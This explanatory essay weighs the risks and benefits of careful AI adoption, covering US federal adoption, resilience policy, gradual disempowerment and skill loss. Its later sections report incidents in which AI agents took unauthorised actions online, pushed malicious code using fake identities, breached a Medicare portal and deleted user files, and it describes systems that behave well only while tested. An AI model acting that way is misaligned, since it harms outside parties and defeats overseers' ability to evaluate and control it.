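People who say that careful adoption limits harm often mean both that it prevents accidents and that it leaves society better able to respond when something goes wrong. In the earlier table of four invented futures, almost all the expected value of safe adoption came from the one in which AGI arrives soon and experience with AI helps people cope. But how much adoption improves society's ability to respond depends on who adopts AI and what they use it for. A country that refuses to pilot a system able to design pathogens can still use other AI to detect an outbreak early, and uses like this are part of the case for premise 6. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI adds very little to anyone's defences.

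### A government that falls behind

Vaintrob thinks the US federal government should adopt AI faster than it is likely to by default. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI will bring dangers that arise faster, and are harder to understand, than the problems governments usually handle.
2. Without good AI tools of its own, the government won't be able to follow what AI companies and their systems are doing, or enforce rules on them.
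3. Groups that use AI well will gain money and influence, and a government that lags will lose power to them.
4. Pressure to automate will keep growing, so an agency that moves slowly now will probably adopt in a hurry later, when the systems are more capable and more dangerous.
5. Fitting AI into government takes years, so the work has to begin before the trouble does.

She sees a precedent in the 2008 financial crisis, which she attributes partly to regulators' understanding not keeping up as the financial sector grew more complex. To illustrate the time needed, she cites a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, planned for navigating the General Services Administration's main portal. *Wired* reported that this would actually take years, because staff would have to map and describe every database by hand.

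She has in mind uses well beyond office chatbots. The agency that enforces export controls could monitor automatically for violations. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could continuously test important computer systems for weaknesses, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could quickly test new AI models. These uses would all help the government respond to AI's dangers, which premise 6 requires.

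Vaintrob also thinks careless adoption could backfire. Agencies might trade reliability for efficiency where they shouldn't, and automated military systems could escalate a conflict. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and automate recklessly in response. Officials could become so used to AI that they stop noticing its risks, and whoever controls the government's systems could gain too much power.

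### How large the gap is

When Vaintrob published her essay in April 2025, the evidence that the public sector lagged behind the private sector in adopting AI looked fairly strong. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% of private-sector job postings but stayed near 0.25% in the public sector. In a late-2024 survey, 12% of public-sector IT managers said their organisation had adopted generative AI, while 28% of American adults used it for work, though the first figure is about organisations and the second is about individuals. The Department of Defense accounted for 82% of the $675 million that federal agencies had committed to AI contracts by August 2023.

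Part of the gap has since closed. In a Gallup poll from late 2025, 43% of public-sector employees said they used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 41% in the private sector, according to Semafor's *More employees are using AI survey finds* (2026). Frequent use was 21% in the public sector and 25% in the private sector. Smart Cities Dive reports that the public-sector figure was 10% in 2023. Gallup adds that government still trails the leading private industries, such as finance, where 40% of employees used AI frequently. The poll includes state employees, so it doesn't measure the federal gap directly.

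Federal agencies also publish lists of their AI uses, with about 3,600 listed for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts this at 69% more than the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives an increase of 105% because it starts from a lower count for 2024. Neither figure reliably measures how fast use is growing. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425. Its spokeswoman attributed the increase to a change in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, Brookings' figure falls to about 50%. The lists leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Of the uses whose status agencies gave, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage.

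A listed tool may also go unused. FedScoop's *Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor* reports that after the State Department put its own chatbot on the staff homepage, an employee still asked whether people were allowed to use it.

The government's use of AI seems to have grown much more than its ability to check it. Brookings found that agencies had left out some required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the "high-impact" uses in operation, those where AI is the main basis for an important decision. Contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, compared with 318 listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024 alone. Collins (2026) reports in *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement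 in New Report* that officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that they lacked experts who could judge suppliers' proposals.

Meanwhile, agencies are moving on to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Vaintrob expected governments to find these especially hard to adopt. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports a survey, paid for by a company that sells agents, in which 15% of federal technology executives said their agencies had already deployed them and another 53% said theirs were exploring or piloting them. If these figures are roughly right, the federal government now lacks expertise more than it lacks AI, and careless adoption is the more immediate danger.

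### Measures that help with both

Several factors affect how quickly the federal government adopts AI, so Vaintrob wants officials to consider measures one at a time. She would start with those that make adoption both faster and safer, such as paying technical staff more, organizing agencies' data, and having agencies accept security approvals that other agencies have already given. The General Services Administration reportedly wanted to use the code editor Cursor but chose another product because Cursor's maker had no plans to go through the long federal security review.

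She also wants safeguards to be few and easy to follow, because agencies will drop burdensome ones when they are short of time, which is most likely in a crisis. Automatic checks inside the software are more likely to stay in place. For high-stakes uses, she recommends testing models in-house, keeping backup systems, and having qualified staff ready to take over. The officials who buy AI should have different incentives from those who regulate its makers. She wants faster adoption mainly at agencies that would have to deal with AI's dangers, including NIST and CISA, and at those that manage important infrastructure.

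Her contingency plans cover two kinds of failure. If the federal government stays weak, independent auditors, foreign governments and AI companies would have to take over some of its safety work. If it rushes to adopt AI after a crisis, teams of outside experts could be ready to join agencies at short notice, with tools they had already tested and a list of mistakes to avoid. These preparations fit well with radical optionality. Winter and Bullock want the government to be ready to regulate AI, but she also wants it to use AI.

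### Whether officials would restrict what they depend on

Some readers were not persuaded. One critic argued that officials who depend on AI will be reluctant to restrict it. Vaintrob had herself suggested that Microsoft benefits from its place in government computing at the country's expense, and the critic thought AI companies could do the same. Vaintrob replied that she shares the worry, but that companies would have even more influence over a government with no expertise of its own, or with only one supplier.

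That reply works well for a government that builds expertise as it adopts AI, but it is a weaker defence of the federal government, which has been adopting AI quickly through contractors while hiring few people who can check the contractors' work.

The same critic thought the United States lacks good AI rules because politicians are unwilling to pass them, and that using AI inside government wouldn't change this. The critic considered California's SB 1047 competent enough. Vaintrob answered that a government needs both willingness and competence, and isn't on track to have the competence. The bill's history supports both views. A veto stopped it, so unwillingness was the immediate obstacle, but DeepSeek's cheap model would soon have made the bill's $100 million threshold obsolete.

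Government contracts also bring AI companies revenue, which may speed up development. Vaintrob thinks this effect is small because private customers matter far more. Civilian agencies had committed only $118 million to AI contracts by August 2023, which supports her view. But the sums have grown. ExecutiveGov reports that in July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs awarded the software company Salesforce a single contract worth up to $1.6 billion to build AI into the department's work.

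The critic also asked for evidence that gradual adoption is safer than rapid expansion. Vaintrob said she was fairly confident that it is, but offered no evidence. The economic models of staged adoption give her claim some support, but only if a small start reveals the harms and people can still withdraw.

A friendlier reader suggested that the government could get many of the benefits without adopting much AI itself. Donors could pay for a think tank that used AI to work out good policies, and officials could read the results. Vaintrob liked the idea but doubted that outsiders would get the right data or the attention of the right people. She was also uneasy about a future in which private contractors held almost all of the federal government's AI capacity.

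### Protective technologies first

Adopters also have to choose what to use AI for. One guiding principle is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the defences arrive first. Bostrom proposed it in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He doubted that people could block a feasible technology for ever, but thought they might influence the order in which technologies arrived. In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

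Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, developed a related idea called "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants people to build technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as clean indoor air to limit epidemics, secure software, and tools that help people judge what they read online. Decentralisation distinguishes d/acc from Bostrom's principle. Buterin wants defences that don't put one authority in charge, which rules out a government that watches everybody, even though it might stop a lot of attackers.

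He has since accepted that this may not be enough if superintelligence comes soon. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to gain time at a critical moment.

Vaintrob and her Forethought colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the principle to AI itself in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They want people to speed up the development of three kinds of AI tool: those that improve forecasts and judgment, those that help rivals negotiate agreements and check compliance, and those that deal with a particular danger, for example by watching for new pathogens or automating research on AI safety. Companies will probably build many of these eventually, but even a small speed-up could matter if a defence then arrived before the danger. Funders could bring tools forward by collecting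 training data or paying for computing power.

The principle is hard to apply when the same technology serves both defence and attack. A model that predicts how a virus will mutate could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. The order of invention also matters less if defenders are slow to adopt new technology. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can use a new capability without the slow organisational change that a hospital or a power company must go through.

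### Finding and repairing software flaws

AI that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such tools often favour defenders, who can search their own systems and fix flaws before anyone attacks. They cite Google, which added language models to its fuzzing tools, programs that test software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. Defenders also have deeper access to their own systems than outsiders do.

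Whether the tools actually favour defenders depends on how quickly they make repairs. Suppose an organisation's software has 4 unrepaired flaws that attackers can find. A new AI tool raises this number to 60. The defenders run the tool and find all 60 immediately, but they need h weeks to repair half of whatever remains. After t weeks, the number still open is

60 × (1/2)^(t/h)

All the figures in this example are invented. Attackers using the tool need two weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. The table shows how many flaws are still open by then, and how much of a head start defenders need to be as safe as they were before the tool existed.

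| | Attackers get the tool at the same time | Attackers get it 12 weeks later | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, h = 1 | 15 | 0 | 2 weeks |
| Hospital, h = 10 | 52 | 23 | 37 weeks |
| Hospital with outside help, h = 4 | 42 | 5 | 14 weeks |

A 12-week delay before the public gets the tool solves the company's problem, but the hospital still has 23 open flaws after the delay, almost six times as many as it began with. Outside help without the delay leaves the hospital with 42, while the delay and outside help together leave it nearly as safe as before. The same tool can therefore strengthen well-staffed defenders and expose slow ones, which need both a head start and help installing repairs.

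The calculation assumes that defenders find every flaw attackers can find. If they missed a tenth of these flaws, 6 would stay open however long the head start lasted, and the tool would leave every organisation in the table worse off. In practice, attackers can also learn where a flaw was from its published repair, which puts anyone who installs the repair late at risk. But developers can run the tool on new programs before releasing them, while attackers have no access to them. The tool may therefore favour attackers for some months and defenders afterwards.

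Repair is a much weaker defence against an engineered pathogen, because developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes many months. AI can probably do more good earlier, by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Resilience and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think experts will ever agree about AI's risks. They also reject settling policy by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by how much harm it would do, since forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to base the probability on. They prefer policies that would be useful, or at least harmless, even if their own assumptions are wrong. They mainly favor resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. The table lists their four categories of policy.

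| Kind of policy | Examples | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | Support for a free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building the means to respond | Research on risks, transparency from developers, technical experts in government | Still helps |
| Defending against particular harms | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to adopt AI | Still helps |
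| Spreading AI and control over it | Open models, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | May make superintelligence harder to control |

They hope people with quite different views of AI can agree on everything except the last row. They would also pursue the policies in that row, but cautiously, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

In the software example, almost everyone could support paying a company to scan its own programs. Some supporters of this protective use might still oppose publishing the scanning model for anyone to download, because nobody could take it back if it turned out to have more dangerous uses.

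Narayanan and Kapoor want AI's benefits to spread, and they call the choice between regulation and diffusion a "false tradeoff". Some rules slow adoption for no good reason. If a law classes everything in the insurance industry as high-risk, software that reads scanned forms may face the same requirements as software that decides claims. But other rules make people more willing to adopt. In 2000 Congress made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. American use of small drones grew rapidly after the aviation regulator set clear requirements in 2016. Similarly, a hospital might adopt a sepsis alarm sooner if the law made clear who would be liable for a missed case.

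They recommend a balance much like Vaintrob's for government's own use of AI. New York City released a chatbot, apparently without enough testing, that told businesses to break the law, and they think mistakes like this reduce trust in a government. But people already ask private chatbots for help with taxes and welfare rules, so a government that offers nothing of its own leaves part of its work to less accountable companies.

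### The case against extraordinary intervention

As Kapoor and Narayanan describe his view, the journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI has so far affected jobs and growth as an ordinary technology would, but he disagrees about safety. He is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI models develop abilities that even their makers don't foresee. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he doesn't specify the rules.

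Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They don't rule such measures out, but they think a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

Their main argument is that restrictions on AI won't last. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great expense, because the weapons need enriched uranium. They think AI has no equivalent requirement and that rival states can match the leading models within months. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers could publish. They recall that the US government once classed encryption software as a weapon under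 its export rules and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

They do accept that short delays can help, because testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They consider Project Glasswing important but not sufficient. In the software example, likewise, the hospital needed far longer than the 12 weeks that were plenty for the company. If restrictions gain only a few months, governments have to use them to protect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies.

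Kapoor and Narayanan's view has some historical support. For years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than any human, and although anyone could download these tools, defenders came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such changes were painful, and that in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. The precedent is less reassuring for biological attacks. They reply that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make all of these harder to get. But resilience depends on society being able to recover, and it might not recover from the worst pandemics.

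They also concede that governments have invested very little in resilience. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and private organisations to work together, which the US federal government isn't good at, whereas a president can restrict a few companies alone. This is a serious difficulty for their position. A strategy that needs a competent government is worth less if the government lacks technical staff, so their case for resilience partly depends on closing the gap in expertise that Vaintrob wants to close.

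### Where Narayanan and Kapoor part from Vaintrob

Vaintrob, Narayanan and Kapoor all want more technical experts in government, rules that distinguish risky uses of AI from harmless ones, and AI in the hands of defenders. They disagree about how much time governments have. Vaintrob fears that AI could soon create dangers to humanity's survival, and that a government without good tools would be unable to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades, which would give a cautious agency time to try things and correct its mistakes.

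They also disagree about what the government should control. Vaintrob wants it to be able to pass and enforce laws on AI development, since companies left to regulate themselves are more likely to release models that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They think regulators are right to focus on how people use AI, with a few exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers. If a government hired fifty AI experts, Vaintrob would probably want many of them to test new models before release, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather send them to help hospitals repair their software.

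## How careful adoption could still do harm

A law firm can test its AI system, monitor it and keep an off switch, but its fees will still help pay for the next, more dangerous model. A hospital can test a system thoroughly and still miss what is wrong with it. Thousands of firms and agencies can each adopt AI carefully and together leave people with much less influence over the economy and the state. These possibilities bear on premise 6, that safeguards limit the harm, and premise 7, that the futures in which careful adoption does harm don't outweigh the rest. In the invented payoff table, safe adoption did better than holding off as long as there was less than about a 27% chance that wide use of AI makes disaster more likely. Whether the real probability is that low depends on how AI use could lead to disaster.

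### Fees that pay for the next model

AI companies spend part of what customers pay them on computing power, which helps them build more capable models. Customers also attract investors. Few people would have bought shares in Anthropic's November flotation if they had expected the company to have no customers. But some spending on AI never reaches the companies that build the most advanced models. Salesforce, for example, will presumably keep much of what the Department of Veterans Affairs pays it.

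To see how much one adopter adds, suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, spends a fixed share of that on computing power for new models, and doubles the spending every year. A law firm pays it $1 million a year. The developer then reaches any given level of spending a little sooner:

years gained = log₂(1 + the firm's fee / the developer's revenue)

With these invented figures, the firm makes each future model arrive about 15 minutes earlier. Ten thousand such firms would make it arrive about three months earlier.

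Fifteen minutes matters more than it seems to because it applies to the whole world. If the eventual model could prevent every death, getting it 15 minutes sooner would save about 1,800 lives. If a year less to prepare raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, losing 15 minutes of preparation would cause about 2,300 deaths in expectation. Either effect is far larger than anything the firm does for its clients, so the campaigner may be right that the fees matter more than the firm's own safeguards, whether the fees do good or harm.

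The effect could easily be smaller. If a developer can raise money from investors at will, it may buy the same amount of computing power whether or not the law firm signs up. If it already has more customers than it can serve, another customer will take the firm's place. The effect could also be larger. If investors value the developer at 20 times its yearly revenue, a customer who pays $1 million a year adds about $20 million to its value, which helps it raise more money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms which keep people closely involved will probably lose business to firms that hand more decisions to AI. One firm's adoption therefore puts pressure on its rivals to follow.

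Supporters of adoption can reply that customers also pay for safety. A hospital won't renew its contract for a system that loses patients' records. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI now lets users inspect what a model has done during a long session, and that its monitoring tools can pause the session until the user reviews a problem. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the share of the company's computing power devoted to improving alignment had risen substantially to a "low double-digit percentage". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company also says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for misaligned behaviour. Both figures come from OpenAI.

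The reply works less well for harm that customers never see. A law firm notices when its software invents a court case, but it loses nothing when an unreleased model misbehaves in the developer's laboratory or breaks into someone else's website. By the time Kwon spoke, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, so public anger may have done more than customers to prompt the extra spending. Even if a low double-digit share of computing power goes to alignment, most of it remains available for building and running more capable models.

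When a hospital pays for an AI system, it can help fund faster AI development. Testing the system in one ward can't detect this effect, because it happens outside the hospital. Buyers can reduce it by choosing narrow tools or older models, or by favouring suppliers that allow outside evaluators. A legal limit on the speed of development would address it much more directly. If a hospital later cancels its subscription, it stops contributing, but the developer keeps the data centres and models that earlier payments helped to fund.

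### Systems that pass their tests

Safe adoption also depends on tests that can tell a dangerous system from a harmless one. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and a test passes all the harmless ones. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous systems, about 2% of those that pass are dangerous. But suppose some dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well until it ends, so that it catches only 20%. Then about 8% of those that pass are dangerous, and a buyer who relies on the test is little safer than one who picks from the untested systems, of which 10% are dangerous.

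Two incidents in 2026 show that even specialists can struggle to predict what an AI system will do. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, using seven AI models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

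AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. Companies don't sell the models in that form. In several runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear to have no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. That rate is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere, partly because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

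The incident is therefore weak evidence about the products a hospital can buy, but better evidence about the hospital's ability to judge them. AISI's staff test dangerous models for a living. They had allowed internet access because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and they admit they didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring didn't detect it until 28 July. A hospital that tests one version of a model and then accepts an upgrade from its supplier could make the same mistake, and it would have far fewer experts to notice.

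The other incident was in Australia, where in June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was looking up answers to questions about Australia for what OpenAI called "an internal evaluation", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI's review found that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names but found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

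The breach took much longer to discover than to repair. According to a timeline based on government emails in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company didn't notify the agency responsible, Services Australia, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next day. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it. An investigation will examine why the government's own systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

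Services Australia wasn't using the agent, so neither holding off on AI nor adopting it carefully would have protected it. It needed a more secure website and a developer that reported incidents promptly. The breach counts against adoption only to the extent that customers' money funds more development, and so more experiments of this kind.

Developers also control much of the evidence that adopters need. In July, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model operating under reduced safeguards. It invited researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the attack. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of the company's own infrastructure.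 In September other researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Even a careful hospital choosing a supplier in August would have had an incomplete record of such incidents.

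There is less evidence of serious failures in ordinary use. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes reports from several developers that the model had deleted important files without permission. The entry is an AI-generated summary and doesn't give the OECD's official view. Without knowing how many people used the model, we can't tell how common the problem was. But careful adoption handles a failure like this quite well, because the people who lost files noticed and anyone with a recent backup could restore them.

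AISI says there is no clear indication that agents have behaved in ordinary use as they did in its exercise. This is only limited reassurance, because a government can miss a breach for 12 weeks. The most useful safeguards are the ones AISI has since adopted. It grants internet access only where a test needs it, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Both would limit the damage if a system passed its tests and still misbehaved. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so withdrawal also works once somebody notices the problem, but it can't undo what an agent has already done to people outside the organisation.

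### Many safe steps

Even if every AI system worked as its buyer intended, people could lose much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without human participation. Being needed gives people more control than they get directly from voting and shopping, and nobody has seen what happens when that need disappears.

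| | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumers do about 70% of the spending | Companies pay for AI instead of wages, so people have less to spend and less say over what companies make |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so ideas that destroy their followers tend to die out | AI systems create and spread ideas that no longer depend on human followers |
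| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Governments tax AI profits instead, and automate their offices and armies |

Governments that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that relied on AI profits to become less accountable too.

Fixing one part of the system can weaken another. Suppose a country taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. The payments replace their wages, but these people now rely on a government that no longer needs them, and they can't strike if it cuts the payments. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of that profit lobbying against the tax.

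In a milder version of this future, people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst version, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI systems put the same resources to more profitable use. Either could happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that refuses to automate loses customers, and a country that refuses falls behind its rivals, so each has a good reason to automate further. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may decide or own, but they think competition would erode such measures unless many countries adopted them together. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the problem.

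Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose power. Wages might disappear, but people would still own companies and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. People with money would keep paying for the culture they liked. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and if developers had solved misalignment, truthful AI advisers would warn them when they were losing it. Davidson does expect power to become concentrated. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

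Members of Kulveit's team reply in *Also very rough response* and the discussion beneath it that property is secure only while a state protects it, and that someone who can't earn a wage has nothing to fall back on if the state stops. They add that culture shapes what people want to buy, so we can't rely on consumers to keep it healthy. People may also keep formal power but lose real control, much as British officials still collect taxes in the king's name though he has little say over the money. A sceptic in the discussion answers that kings lost their power through revolts and executions, which resembles a violent takeover more than a gradual drift.

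One of the replies was that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This is already out of date, because Anthropic has since gone public and ordinary investors can buy its shares, though only if they have savings to invest.

Davidson's criticism is a weaker defence of premise 7 than it appears, because a nurse who has lost her job and her political influence is not much better off if a few hundred rich people have kept theirs. His stronger point is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People will understand it better once it begins, and they may have capable AI to help them. That is a good reason not to design detailed remedies now, but it depends on people still having enough influence to act when they see what is happening, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that influence.

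Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist much earlier. He objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if nobody would organise against losing a livelihood. Expectations also matter. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and fear of AI could similarly produce protest movements and new political coalitions before the technology has done much. If he is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but serious social conflict, which would also be a harm of adoption, becomes more likely.

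No trial in a single firm could detect gradual disempowerment, because the firm's customers and managers may all be better off. Governments would have to measure it across the country. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make, and how complicated laws have become. A country that acted on early warnings could still require people to make certain decisions, which would be much harder after companies had closed the departments that used to make them.

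### Skills that nobody practises

Adoption is also harder to reverse if people forget how to do the work. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models this with a stock of skill, z, between 0 and 1. It represents the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and people maintain it by diagnosing, experimenting and correcting mistakes for themselves. If s is the amount of this practice, also between 0 and 1, then in Battu's main illustration

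change in skill = 4 × s × z² × (1 − z) − (1 − s) × z

The first part is what practice adds, and the second is what people lose without it. z is squared to reflect that a skill is harder to rebuild once it is weak, because fewer mentors and working routines are left to learn from. AI use, a, replaces some practice, so s = 0.85 − 0.6 × a.

| AI use | Practice | Level at which skill settles | Level below which skill collapses |
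|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Above 0.58 | Below 0.50 | 0 | Any level |

Moderate use of AI reduces an organisation's skill, and heavy use destroys it. If the organisation stops using AI while its skill is above 0.05, the skill recovers by itself. Below that level, skill keeps declining even without AI, and the organisation has to retrain people to restore it.

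On these numbers, an organisation has a long time to change its mind. If a skill that nobody practises halves every two years, it would take about 15 years of full AI use to fall from 0.95 to 0.05, the level below which it can't recover even without AI. But the numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If practice builds skill only a quarter as fast, that threshold rises to 0.23, and skill eventually collapses at any level of AI use above about 0.08.

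Managers may not notice that skill is declining, because the work they normally check keeps improving. The loss becomes apparent when conditions change and the organisation needs a new way of working. In the model, the chance of making such a change falls exponentially as skill declines. If an organisation with full skill has a 10% chance of managing a difficult change in a given year, one with half the skill has roughly a 1% chance.

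Battu also explains why private users would adopt too much AI. They receive all of today's productivity gain, but other people share the benefit of their skill, for example when experienced staff train newcomers or explain their reasoning in public. With the functions in Battu's appendix, AI use of about 0.47 is best for society, but private users do best by raising it to 1 and letting the skill collapse. The gap is so wide because Battu assumes private users give future skill only about a sixteenth of the weight that society does.

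Battu hasn't fitted the model to data, so it shows that private adoption could exceed the social optimum, not that it does. The result also reverses if AI leads people to explore more. For example, a diagnostic tool might have a doctor enter her own opinion first, then require her to choose among several alternatives. The same AI model could therefore build or erode doctors' skill, depending on how each hospital sets up the tool.

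Careful adopters can test for this loss of skill, provided they test people as well as the software. Battu suggests giving similar teams the same AI with different interfaces, then taking the AI away and setting them an unfamiliar problem. A hospital could run a similar test every year and protect some time for staff to work unaided. A short pilot would probably miss the effect, since skills take years to fade. An off switch is also much less useful if nobody remembers how to do the job without the AI.

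### Officials who can refuse

Governments rely on their officials' skills, and occasionally on their refusal to follow orders. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that AI could remove this check in areas where governments have exclusive powers, such as the military, intelligence and punitive law enforcement. A leader who no longer needed human soldiers would not have to worry about their disobeying. Cheap surveillance would also make it easier to prosecute political opponents, and faster administration would remove delays that have often frustrated would-be autocrats.

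Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 50 officers, each of whom has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 obey is about 8%. If obedient AI systems replace 40 of them, the chance that the remaining 10 all obey is about 60%. Replacing the first officer raises the chance by less than half a percentage point, so an agency that reviewed each replacement separately might approve all 40.

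Solving misalignment doesn't remove this danger, because an AI system that faithfully helps a leader stage a coup is doing what its user wants. Forethought considers the risk similar in importance to misalignment and thinks far fewer people are working on it. Suppliers would struggle to intervene, since government contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how officials use their systems. Legislators often lack the access and expertise to check this use themselves.

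Forethought wants legislatures to limit how much autonomous force any one person can command, and to require several people to authorise the most dangerous uses. AI systems in government might have to follow the law even when an official tells them to break it, although someone would first have to decide which laws they should follow and how to interpret them. Agencies would also have to log their use of AI and report suspicious activity to an outside body, such as a court or congressional committee. AI has an advantage over human officials here because it can produce a complete record that other systems can search. But a record helps only if its readers are independent of the leader, and much of this work is secret.

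These safeguards would slow adoption in some agencies. This concerns Forethought because a democracy that falls behind its foreign rivals may not survive, even with its checks and balances intact. It therefore favours rules that add real protection without giving up much capability. That position is compatible with Vaintrob's proposal that the federal government should adopt AI faster, particularly since Forethought also wants legislators and judges to use more of it. Rapid adoption would make a coup easier if an army used AI to replace its soldiers, but not if an agency used it to test software for weaknesses.

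The timing of AI rules matters most for the military. A hospital's managers have a reason to switch off a harmful system, because they want their patients to live. A leader who has used AI to escape the control of courts and parliament has no such reason, and the people who might once have forced him to give it up may no longer have the means. Legislatures therefore have to pass the rules before the military depends on the systems. Forethought thinks this is feasible in the United States, where Congress has to pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year and can add provisions to them more easily than it can pass a separate law.
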